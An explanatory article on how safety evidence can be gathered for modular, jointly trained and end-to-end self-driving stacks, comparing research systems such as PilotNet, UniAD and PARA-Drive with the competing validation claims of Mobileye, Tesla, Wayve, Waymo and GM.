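# Verifying the safety of modular and end-to-end self-driving systems

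## What are modular and end-to-end driving stacks?

The driving stack is the software that turns a self-driving vehicle's sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Engineers usually divide its work into three tasks. Perception detects other road users, lanes and free space around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, meaning a path with timings, and a controller converts it into commands for the steering and brakes. A modular stack has a separate part for each task, and the parts pass each other defined outputs, called interfaces, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole stack to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control command, and they don't have to define any interfaces in between.

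Both approaches are decades old. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a small neural network that followed roads using images from a camera and a laser range finder. The network had 29 hidden units and was trained on 1,200 simulated road images. It then steered a converted van along 400 metres of woodland path at half a metre per second. A hand-tuned image-processing program from the same university drove the course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour. Modular stacks then led for a long time. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses Stanley, which won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a driverless desert race, as its example of a modular stack. The chip company NVIDIA revived the end-to-end idea in 2015 and 2016 with PilotNet (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues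 (2023) presented UniAD, which trained perception, prediction and planning modules as one network. From about that year, companies including Tesla also turned to end-to-end training. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this change as a move from rule-based driving to "large driving models".

An example shows how the designs differ. A self-driving vehicle is approaching a van stopped at the kerb of a two-way street. A cyclist comes out from behind the van, with only the front wheel and part of a helmet visible at first, and turns into the lane.

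### Separately built modules

In a modular stack, the detector places a labelled three-dimensional box around the cyclist. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates her speed, a predictor produces a few likely paths, and the planner brakes or steers around her. Engineers who replay the log can read each of these outputs and see in which frame the box appeared and whether the predictor predicted that the cyclist would enter the lane. They can also test the detector on labelled images and the planner on invented lists of objects, without a vehicle. Each module is trained separately with its own objective. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* credits this arrangement with making debugging easier and letting developers replace one component without changing the others.

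Hu and colleagues observed in 2023 that most industrial driving systems ran a standalone model for each task. These models are largely neural networks, and hand-written rules remain mainly in planning. An engineer can therefore read the box that a modular system draws around a cyclist, but the computation that produced it is about as opaque as anything in an end-to-end system.

The box also discards visual information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* lists this as a disadvantage of modular stacks, because a planner that receives only object locations cannot use indirect cues, such as a shadow moving under the van. Filtering can remove the object entirely. While only the wheel is visible, the detector's confidence may be below the threshold for reporting an object, and the planner then receives no information about the cyclist.

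Testing a module alone also has a limitation, which Hu and colleagues note in the supplement to their paper, *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Most motion prediction datasets supply boxes drawn by human annotators. A high score on them shows how a predictor performs with a perfect box around a cyclist, but on the road the box will arrive late and its position will jitter.

### Modules trained jointly: UniAD

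UniAD keeps the modules but changes what they pass to each other to queries. A query is a vector of numbers that represents one thing in the scene, such as a road user or a lane. A shared encoder turns images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid over the ground around the vehicle with a set of learned numbers in each cell. Each query is filled with information from this grid by attention, a weighted lookup whose weights the network learns in training.

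When the cyclist's wheel appears, a detection query in the tracking module (TrackFormer) registers her as a new road user, and a track query then follows her through later frames until she leaves the scene. MapFormer marks lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. MotionFormer combines the cyclist's query with those of the van, the lanes and the self-driving vehicle, and forecasts several possible paths for all the road users at once. OccFormer predicts which grid cells will be occupied at each future time step, and by which road user. The planner combines the self-driving vehicle's query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), consults the feature grid again and produces a series of waypoints.

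One further step runs only while the system is driving, not in training. An optimiser adjusts the waypoints to minimise the cost

f(τ) = λ₁ ‖τ − τ̂‖₂ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

where τ̂ is the planner's proposal, τ the adjusted trajectory and Ôₜ the predicted occupancy at time t. The first term holds the trajectory near the proposal. In the second, D adds a penalty for each occupied cell within a fixed distance of the waypoint; the penalty falls off along a bell curve as the distance grows. For the cyclist this means a push away from the cells where OccFormer expects her to be. But the formula sets one cost against another and forbids nothing. With a large enough λ₁ the cheapest trajectory can still cross an occupied cell, and if OccFormer has missed the cyclist, the second term contains nothing to push against.

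Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping together for six passes through the data, then trained all the modules together for 20 more, so that training also adjusted the perception weights to reduce errors in the final plan. The engineer can still read tracks, maps, forecasts and occupancy, and can score each against labelled data, as Hu and colleagues did. But she can test less of the system in isolation. MotionFormer takes queries rather than boxes as input, so she cannot simply give it a corrected box for a cyclist and see what it predicts, and a better tracker from another supplier would not work without retraining.

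A subtler difference is that UniAD's planner has direct access to the feature grid, so the readable outputs do not contain everything that shaped the plan. Hu and colleagues mention scenes in which the trajectory stayed reasonable although tracking had failed to detect an object. This robustness is useful on the road, but it makes it harder to argue from correct detections to correct plans, because the plan no longer depends on the detections alone.

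### One network from sensors to trajectory

PilotNet is a pure example of an end-to-end stack. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained its nine-layer network, with about 250,000 parameters, to convert the image from a single front camera into a steering command, expressed as 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The training examples came from about 72 hours of human driving, with no labels for lane markings or other cars. For each image, training reduced the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. Because good drivers seldom drift out of lane, the team added images shifted or rotated to look as if the car had drifted, each paired with a command that would bring it back within two seconds.

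PilotNet only steered and followed lanes, so it could not have handled the cyclist. Its modern successors use more cameras and output a whole trajectory, which can include braking. In the street scene, the waypoints would bunch together short of the van. The engineer cannot tell from the input images and output waypoints whether the network responded to the cyclist, the van or a car braking ahead. She can also inspect the network's activations. When Bojarski and colleagues did this with PilotNet, they found the outline of an unpaved road in the first two layers, but mostly noise when the input was a picture of a forest. These two examples illustrate that the network had learned road features without labels, but they do not give an engineer a pass-or-fail test for cyclist detection.

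The network also has no smaller part to take out and test, because only the whole has a defined job. NVIDIA's engineers intended the last layers of their network as a controller, but *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) states that training all the layers together leaves no hard boundary between extracting features and steering. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that if the output is a trajectory, software can still check it for collisions, comfort and departures from the drivable area, which is much harder with a bare steering command.

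Bojarski and colleagues defended end-to-end driving by arguing that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy for people to understand, and that a system without them can optimise the driving itself. Hu and colleagues argued that planning directly in this way is inadequate in safety guarantees and interpretability, especially in busy city traffic. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the first is about how well the system might learn to drive and the second is about how well anyone can show that it does. Bojarski and colleagues themselves listed methods for verifying the network's robustness as future work.

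### Readable outputs beside the plan

A hybrid stack is a jointly trained system that also produces explicit objects, maps or trajectories for checking. Some companies call theirs "compound AI". UniAD is a hybrid whose planner uses the other modules, but a hybrid can also be built with a planner that doesn't use them.

*PARA-Drive*, a 2024 design by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues at NVIDIA Research, runs mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning in parallel from one bird's-eye-view feature map. The planner receives only that feature map and data about the vehicle's own state and route, with no output from the other three modules. Developers train all four modules together, but on the road they can switch off mapping and the two prediction modules, or run them at a lower rate, while the planner keeps running.

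In the street scene, the screen shows a box around the cyclist and a trajectory that slows down. Both are computed from the same learned representation, and neither is computed from the other. The box is therefore good evidence that the features contain information about a cyclist there, but weaker evidence that the planner slowed the car because of her. An onboard checker (a separate component that accepts, alters or rejects trajectories) could still compare the box with the planned trajectory. Engineers can score the box, the map and the forecast separately, but even perfect scores on all three would leave the planner untested.

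Training the system to produce the readable outputs also shaped the features that the planner uses. When Weng and colleagues trained a planner that used only the feature map without occupancy prediction, its collision rate on recorded data rose from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent. All their results come from recordings, as they acknowledge, so the figures compare designs and do not measure safety on the road.

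### A range of designs

There is no obvious line between modular and end-to-end designs in the range from PilotNet to a fully separated stack. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) classifies planners as end-to-end whether they skip perception and prediction or learn object detection or depth estimation as auxiliary tasks. *UniTeD* (2026), a recent system in UniAD's line, generates perception outputs and the plan in a single joint process. In the PARA-Drive study, Weng and colleagues started from UniAD and removed or added connections between modules one at a time. Each variant was a working driving stack, with slightly different grounds for being called modular.

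Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded and see the recurring design question as where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. They also distinguish auxiliary supervision from auxiliary interfaces, which matters for verification. If developers train a network to draw boxes around cyclists but remove that output before release, the network has had richer training than PilotNet, but engineers have no more outputs to inspect while the vehicle drives. If the boxes remain available on the road, they are an interface that people or software can monitor, though this takes extra computing time and calibration.

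An architecture's label is therefore less useful to a tester than knowing which explicit outputs the stack produces while the vehicle drives, whether the planner depends on them, and whether the tester can replace them with chosen values. A modular stack has explicit outputs that its planner uses and a tester can replace, whereas PilotNet has no such outputs. UniAD and PARA-Drive both produce readable outputs, but only UniAD's planner takes input from the other modules, and that input consists largely of queries that no tester can write by hand.

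### Kinds of evidence

Verification means showing that a system or part meets its written specification. For example, a detector's specification might require it to report a cyclist within a set time once half of her is visible. Validation means showing that the system is safe enough in its intended use, including in situations the specification doesn't cover. The detector's specification might not cover a cyclist when only a wheel is visible. Interfaces between modules help with verification because they provide something precise to check against.

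Both are relative to an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. The developer collects the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Much of that evidence comes from tests on recordings or in simulators. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded data, and its choices do not change what happens next. If the human driver in the recording braked for a cyclist and the network would have driven on, the recording still shows the car braking and the cyclist unharmed. The test records the distance between the two trajectories, or perhaps a calculated overlap with the cyclist's position. Guan and colleagues stress that such tests cannot measure recovery from the system's own mistakes and may penalise a safe trajectory because the human chose another.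 In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene and the behaviour of other road users, so a network that drives on can hit the simulated cyclist, but the results depend on the simulator. UniAD's developers validated it only in open-loop tests, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024).

Some tests fall in between. NVIDIA's simulator for PilotNet replayed recorded video but shifted each new frame to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. The other traffic did not respond to the car. When the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and moved the car back to the centre. Bojarski and colleagues deducted six seconds for each intervention and reported the remaining time as "autonomy". They also reported that on real roads the car steered itself for about 98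 per cent of a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns. If each takeover on the road also lasted six seconds, that would be around twelve takeovers an hour. This was a fair result for a research prototype, but the car still needed a human driver to take over.

Driving systems differ in whether a human must supervise them. A driver assistance system, such as the one Tesla sells, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, performs the whole driving task without supervision within its operational design domain. Its safety case can't rely on an attentive human to brake for a cyclist if the software does not. The safety case for driver assistance can, but it then needs evidence that the human will brake.

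### The question

The question of whether modular or end-to-end systems are safer is too broad to answer from their architecture. A narrower question is which safety claims developers can support for each design, what evidence they need, and what resources it takes to gather that evidence.

Testers need different evidence for different safety claims. They can measure whether the system detects cyclists early enough at an obvious point in a modular stack, UniAD or PARA-Drive, but with a single network they must infer detection from behaviour. To prove that the planned trajectory never enters space that a cyclist occupies, they need an explicit description of that space, and the proof is only as good as the description. Showing that the vehicle injures fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do within its operational design domain requires no interface, only a very large amount of driving.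 Labelling data for every interface is expensive, and so is extra computing on board. If developers change one separate module, the other modules' test results remain valid, but the whole vehicle's do not. Joint retraining can change every part at once, which puts all the earlier results in doubt.

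## What do developers on each side claim about validation?

Companies that build driving stacks disagree about how much evidence a safety case needs and where to look for it. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, argues that developers must split the driving task into parts to keep the amount of data manageable. Tesla and the London company Wayve each train a single network and test its overall behavior. Waymo and General Motors (GM) train their stacks jointly but keep explicit outputs that they can check. Mobileye's argument includes a mathematical proof, while the other companies have made theirs mostly in blog posts, talks and interviews. All five companies sell the designs they defend.

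### Mobileye's sample-complexity argument

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares end-to-end training with "semantic abstraction", its term for a modular stack whose parts each have a clear meaning. Sample complexity is the number of examples a developer needs to reach a given failure rate with a given confidence. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

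They first consider a system that testers can judge only as a whole. Let ε be the highest acceptable probability of failure on one example. Suppose a tester only has to distinguish a system with failure probability ε from one with failure probability 2ε. The worse system fails about once in 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer examples the tester will probably see no failure from either. Validation therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or around a billion for a failure rate of one in a billion. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

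They then split one safety function into events that must coincide before anything goes wrong. Let z₁ mean that the detector misses a vehicle somewhere in the image, and z₂ that a vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. The function that prevents collisions with vehicles fails (event g) when both happen:

P[g] = P[z₂] · P[z₁ | z₂]

The argument assumes that P[z₁ | z₂] ≤ P[z₁], meaning the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this reasonable because vehicles in dangerous positions are close and so easier to detect, and because rare kinds of vehicle appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead. The assumption gives P[g] ≤ P[z₂] · P[z₁]. If the detector misses a vehicle in one image in 10,000, and a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one image in 1,000, the function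 fails in at most one image in ten million. A tester can estimate both rates from far fewer images than that.

The general version tolerates some dependence between the events. They call z₁ "c-approximately independent" of z₂ if P[z₁ | z₂] ≤ c · P[z₁]. When T events must all coincide, and each is c-approximately independent of the ones before it,

P[g] ≤ cᵀ · ∏ₜ P[zₜ]

In their example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, which gives a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The tester establishes each rate with a standard result: if an event never occurs in m random examples, its probability is at most 4 log(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. About 23 million examples without any of the three events would be enough for an overall confidence of 99 per cent. A direct test of the same claim would need around 10¹⁸ examples. Their abstract uses the word "exponentially"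 because, with T coinciding events, the number of examples grows roughly with the T-th root of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε itself.

For the whole system, with one gⱼ for each safety function, they prove that

P[system fails] ≤ 2 Σⱼ P[gⱼ] + P[system fails | no function fails]

provided that all the functions work at least half the time. They expect the sum to be tiny and assume that the last term is close to zero. Their example of what remains in it is a tyre exploding.

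### Whether the assumptions hold

The cyclist who comes out from behind the van is a counterexample to the assumption about detection. She is dangerous because the van hid her until she was close, which also makes the detector more likely to miss her than a typical road user. If it misses people in her position 100 times as often, c is 100 and the bound is 100 times weaker. The van may also block both the camera and the lidar at once, so adding a sensor doesn't necessarily add an independent event.

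Testers can measure c, but random driving is a poor way to do it. They would need many cases in which a road user was in danger and went undetected, and those are too rare to wait for. Testers can stage dangerous scenes or select them from logs to test a single detector. To test a second sensor, they also need enough dangerous scenes in which the first sensor has failed, and these are much harder to get.

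The last term is a larger gap. The construction assumes that the car avoids every vehicle it detects. The last term therefore has to cover cases where the planner receives a correct box around the cyclist but misjudges the distance, along with every kind of failure nobody thought to list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not bound this term, and measuring it directly again takes about 1/ε examples. Their proof also establishes only how many examples it takes to show that a failure rate is low, although they claim in the abstract that the exponential difference applies to training.

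Auxiliary outputs weaken the training argument further, as Mobileye's own *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) acknowledges. The paper describes a network with one output for vehicle control and another for the "sensing state", a model of the road users, road layout and obstacles around the vehicle. It accepts that this network is still technically end-to-end and says that the extra output reduces the data the network needs. A farm vehicle parked on the shoulder rarely changes how a car should drive, so a network trained only on control commands learns little from it. A network that must also detect the farm vehicle learns what one looks like before one appears directly ahead. The 2016 argument about training is therefore much stronger against PilotNet than against UniAD or PARA-Drive.

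The auxiliary output helps less with validation. Multiplying the two rates gives a collision rate only if the planner responds to the detector's output, and PARA-Drive's planner never receives that output. The proof requires a set of observable events that must all happen before a collision. Developers can add such an event to any architecture, for example with an onboard checker that would have to fail at the same time as the planner for a collision to occur.

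### Bias, variance and rare cases

Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua later made a broader case in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023). They argued that regulators should be able to decide how a car trades speed against the risk that a child runs out between parked cars, and that developers must be able to fix a reproducible mistake at once without making other behaviour worse. They concluded that an end-to-end approach was "neither necessary nor sufficient". Much of their evidence came from language models, including reports that GPT-4 had got worse as its developers tried to improve it. This evidence applies only indirectly to driving, at best.

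In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz restated the dispute as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Bias is error from a design that cannot represent everything that matters, and variance is error from fitting the training examples too closely to generalise well to new ones. A sensing state adds bias, since it may omit something like the shadow under the van, but it reduces variance. An end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs more data to control the variance. They concede that the network still has some bias, because it must fit on the car's computer, and that an engineered stack can include a subsystem that bypasses the sensing state.

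Mobileye and its carmaker customers aim for 10⁷ hours between critical interventions before a driver may look away from the road. Using a public tracker, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate about 10 hours for the version of Tesla's supervised system then on sale, which is now more than two years old. Their next calculation starts instead with a hypothetical fleet that has already reached 10⁶ hours, and whose remaining failures come from 1,000 rare cases, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Developers must eliminate 900 of these cases to reach 10⁷ hours. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day meet about one case a day, so the two estimate that this would take around three years, even if every fix works and causes no new failure. That is too optimistic, because the remaining cases turn up less often as developers fix the others. Under the same assumptions, the expected time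 is about 2,300 days, or a little over six years.

They admit that nobody knows how the real rare cases are distributed, and they published no measurements for their claim that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single network. Their practical example of a safe engineered system was Waymo, but Waymo now trains its stack jointly, so its recent record is no longer evidence specifically for separately trained parts. In *Compound AI* (2025), Mobileye itself described combining end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms, independently developed layers and several kinds of sensor. The company gave figures for the speed of its chip but none for failures.

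### Tesla: ill-defined interfaces and human preferences

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the company's choice of a single network in a conference keynote, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said Tesla used to build explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. But he considers the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined". It can lose critical information, and developers find it hard to pass the uncertainty in perception on to the planner. He added that the running time of conventional branching code can vary, while a single network has a predictable delay. A predictable delay would also help with verification, because testers can check the maximum against a specification.

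His other reason is that people's driving preferences are hard to write as code. A car may have to choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and a fixed penalty for entering that lane would often lead to the wrong choice. He showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road, and another reversing to go around some geese standing still. In a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that a network trained on human driving learns human values.

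Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye had already objected to this. People often roll through stop signs, and the two cite Elon Musk's account of how Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. So somebody still had to write a rule, but in the software that selects the data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that mistakes there are harder to find than mistakes in driving code. Elluswamy's examples make a good case for having a system learn to choose between a puddle and an empty lane, but a legal duty to stop is much easier to state and test.

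Elluswamy called evaluation the most difficult of the problems he discussed, and warned that good open-loop results may not translate into good driving. Tesla can prompt the same network to produce occupied space, objects, traffic lights or an explanation in plain language, which he said "gives some guarantees" about safety. He didn't specify the guarantees, and he also said that the control actions are the only outputs that matter in the car. An occupancy map can help an engineer diagnose a fault, but it guarantees nothing about the steering unless the system prevents the car from steering into space the map marks as occupied.

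His more substantial proposal is closed-loop testing in a learned simulator, a network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Tesla can replay an old failure with a new driving network. In his example, the car originally came close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a parked vehicle, but with the newer network it moved aside earlier. Engineers can also make another vehicle cut across the car's path without changing the rest of the scene. These are useful regression tests that need no internal interface. But Elluswamy presented selected videos and gave no failure rates or measurements of how often simulated and real driving agree.

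### Wayve's behavioural safety case

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone would not make a driving network safe. He said Wayve designs its architecture so that it can build a behavioural safety case. He did not define the term, but it suggests an argument based on how the vehicle acts across many situations. He called it naive to expect to trace an intelligent machine's decision to a single line of code, but said that Wayve has good tools for understanding its networks and that regulators or engineers could ask a language-trained driving model to explain its decisions. The answers could help find faults, but they are also outputs of the network and may not describe what caused the car to brake.

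Simulation is also central to Wayve's account of validation. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates video from several cameras at once, for roads in the UK, the US and Germany, and lets developers specify common or rare scenes. The model can also take learned representations from Wayve's own driving model as input. These give developers control over the scene, but the simulation could then lack details that the driving model fails to represent. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in early studies of GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, simulated tests closely matched results on the road. A tester would want to know how often the two agreed, and whether they agreed in near-collisions as well as ordinary driving.

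Wayve has also worked with the University of Warwick on a framework called OASISS, which ties the testing of datasets to the operational design domain. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) presents it as independent of the system's design, and Innovate UK Business Connect describes the methods as suitable for separate AI components and fully end-to-end systems. A tester can check a dataset for cyclists emerging from behind vans at dusk, for example, without examining the network's internals. Good coverage shows that the test included the right situations, but the developer must still publish how the vehicle performed in them.

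Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve's system also produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told him that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unusual situations, while human drivers adapt cautiously when they don't know what comes next. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, which plans to use the system in a van, called it the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see into. If the safety map is available while the vehicle drives, Wayve's system is closer to a hybrid than its "end-to-end" label suggests.

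Wayve's claims about the safety of its approach remain commercial assertions until it publishes failure data. Its London service with Uber began under human supervision in September 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*, so it does not yet depend on a safety case for driving without a human.

### Waymo and GM: explicit outputs beside learned ones

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's current self-driving system. The Waymo Foundation Model has two encoders. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, semantic labels and learned representations. The other encoder, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes that need more reasoning. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, it can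 prompt the car to take another route. A World Decoder uses both encoders' output to predict what other road users will do and to produce maps, trajectories and signals for validating those trajectories. Training sends error signals back through the whole model. Waymo then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large ones do, and puts the smaller models in its cars.

Waymo describes three uses for the explicit objects and road layout. In the car, they allow correctness and safety checks, and a separate validation layer also verifies each trajectory. In simulation, Waymo can compute how a world made of objects and roads develops and then generate the matching sensor data, which takes less computation than generating everything as video. In evaluation, they provide verifiable feedback for reinforcement learning and for the Critic, a model that grades the driving.

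Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share blind spots. If that model represents half-hidden cyclists badly, the Driver may miss them, the Simulator may seldom generate them and the Critic may not flag the Driver's mistake. Such coinciding failures also weaken Mobileye's multiplication. Waymo also uses human judgement and road data, but it has not published how often the Critic misses errors that people find.

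The August post rejects both systems built from many small specialised modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", and systems that are a single black box. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has tried such systems and runs a large driverless service, so this could be important evidence, but the company has published neither the safety bar nor the results. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start.

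GM's position is close to Waymo's. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a shared encoder with decoders that produce readable tracks and maps. The trajectory generator receives both these outputs and the learned representations. Guardrails then check its trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. In training, the tracks and maps also help penalise collisions and boundary violations. Agarwal says these explicit outputs let engineers test components, attribute faults and explain behaviour to regulators. He thinks adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end network would improve it, but that the network would remain hard to inspect and validate.

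Kendall takes the opposite view. He told Sequoia Capital that combining a rules-based stack with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. Neither GM nor Wayve has published a comparison to support its view. Component tests also provide limited evidence about GM's design, because its trajectory generator, like UniAD's planner, has a second source of information.

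### How different are the companies?

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the companies exaggerate their differences. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has described "end-to-end" as a training strategy that developers can apply to a modular stack. According to the article, removing Waymo's Sensor Fusion Encoder would leave a model much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which the article suggests may have a similar purpose, though it reports finding no details of how the sub-system works.

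This is convincing about how the companies train their systems, but the evidence they can collect still differs. Waymo says its cars use explicit objects to check trajectories while driving, whereas Elluswamy describes Tesla's readable outputs mainly as aids to training and debugging.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous-vehicle safety, has no self-driving system to sell. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, he calls end-to-end learning "seductive" for companies because it removes much of the labelling and programming and gets the first 90 per cent working with less effort. He considers it dangerous, and says the new system may look better only because nobody has enough experience with it to know its problems. He wants a middle layer that people can "wiretap" to see what the system is processing.

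Before Waymo described its foundation model, Koopman warned that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that it would be "a really suspect claim" to say the old safety data carried over. Waymo cites its crash record in both of its posts but doesn't say when its fleet changed to the new model. Koopman's objection would be weaker if most of the miles in that record came after the change, or if Waymo showed that each new version performed at least as well as the last. The objection also applies to Tesla and Wayve whenever they retrain the whole network.

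Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, which works with Wayve, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop but that he wouldn't call either technology safer.

### Disagreements that evidence could decide

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how long a car should wait for a line of chickens and how much say regulators should have in that decision. Measurements can't settle those questions. Other parts of the dispute are factual, and the companies already have much of the data that would help resolve them.

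Mobileye's argument depends on how often sensors fail at the same time. A developer could use its logs and staged tests to report how often each sensor misses a road user, both in dangerous scenes and overall, and how often two sensors miss the same one. If the rates are much higher in dangerous scenes than overall, testing parts separately saves far less data than the 2016 proof suggests.

The distribution of rare failures matters more to Tesla and Wayve. Their approach looks promising if most serious interventions have causes that the developer has seen before and can remove by retraining. If new causes keep appearing at the same rate, or each retraining brings back old ones, Mobileye's pessimism is justified. Fleet records sorted by cause and software version would show which is happening. Kendall says Wayve needed only hundreds of hours of US data to come within 10 per cent of its best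 performance. That is encouraging about adaptation, but such an average can hide failures that occur once in a million hours.

Developers could test whether interfaces lose important information by training the same stack on the same data with and without a direct path around the interfaces. Weng and colleagues made such comparisons for PARA-Drive, but only on recordings. Closed-loop comparisons would also help settle whether explicit structure makes a learned planner better or worse, a question on which Kendall and Agarwal disagree.

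All the end-to-end and hybrid developers rely on simulators, so the accuracy of those simulators affects nearly every other claim. Waabi, another self-driving company, considers a simulator realistic if the system drives in it as it would in the same real situation. Developers can test that by staging a scene on a track, reproducing it in the simulator and comparing the two trajectories. They would need to choose the scenes before seeing the results and include near-misses, where a small difference in timing determines whether the simulated car hits a cyclist.

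A company could run a similar test of Koopman's doubt about old safety data. Before releasing a retrained system, it could publish the failure rate it predicts from simulations and the previous version's miles, then compare that prediction with the actual failure rate on the road.

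## How do errors travel from perception to planning?

Suppose the car drives on towards the cyclist who came out from behind the van. The planner may have relied on a mistake by an earlier module, such as a wrong estimate of her speed. Or every module may have met its specification, but the interface had no field for information the planner needed. Engineers can often separate these explanations by replaying the log with corrected values. If the planner brakes once it receives her true position and speed, the fault was in an earlier module. If it still doesn't brake, either the planner is at fault or the interface doesn't carry enough information.

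According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modular interfaces typically pass on position, velocity, acceleration, distance and similar quantities. They leave out indirect cues, such as the shadow under the van, and signs of unusual behaviour. *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) describes camera images as a richer source of such signs than boxes. A cyclist who wobbles while looking at her phone might have the same box as one who is watching the road. To solve this problem, developers would have to add a field to the interface and build a planner that uses it, rather than make the detector more accurate.

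### How errors grow on the way

If the detector misses a cyclist, the predictor has nothing to forecast. If it detects her late, the car has less distance in which to brake. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² would stop after 13.8 metres, just short of a cyclist who appears 15 metres ahead, if it braked immediately. If it started braking half a second later, it would hit her at about 32 km/h. Processing delay has the same effect, and the delays of successive modules add up, even if each module seems fast in its own test. A tracker that waits for several frames before it confirms a new object, for instance, adds a few tenths of a second.

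Trackers also make identity errors. In every frame, the tracker has to decide which new box belongs to which known road user. If the cyclist passes close to a pedestrian, it may swap the two, and the predictor then gives her the pedestrian's history. It may also treat her as a new object, with no history at all. The simplest estimate of speed shows why this matters. It divides the distance between two measured positions by the time Δt between them. If each position has a random error of typical size σ, the typical error in the speed is

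σᵥ = √2 · σ / Δt

With σ = 0.2 metres and one second of history, the speed error is about 0.28 m/s. If the tracker has just lost her history and has only two frames, 0.1 seconds apart, the error is 2.8 m/s, about twice walking speed. The typical position error in a two-second forecast then rises from 0.7 to 5.8 metres. Real trackers use better estimates, but they also need history to average out the noise.

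Other errors come from discarding probabilities. For example, a detector that reports only objects with a probability of at least 50 per cent will omit a half-hidden cyclist to whom it assigns 30 per cent. Let B be the harm from braking and H the harm from a collision that braking would prevent. The planner should brake whenever the probability p of a cyclist satisfies p > B/H, which may be far below 50 per cent, but it can't apply this rule to an object it never receives. Developers have a reason to set high thresholds, because detectors produce many low-probability false alarms, and a car that braked for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and likely to be hit from behind.

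Even when an object passes the threshold, most forecasting methods neglect the uncertainty in the estimates they receive from perception (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021). If the errors in position and speed are independent, with standard deviations σₚ and σᵥ, then a forecast h seconds ahead should have a variance of at least σₚ² + h²σᵥ². A forecaster that treats the estimates as exact leaves out both terms, so its predicted paths are too tightly bunched and the planner may leave too little room around the cyclist. Ivanovic and colleagues propose passing the uncertainty on to the forecaster. This requires the interface to carry more information, but it doesn't require an end-to-end system.

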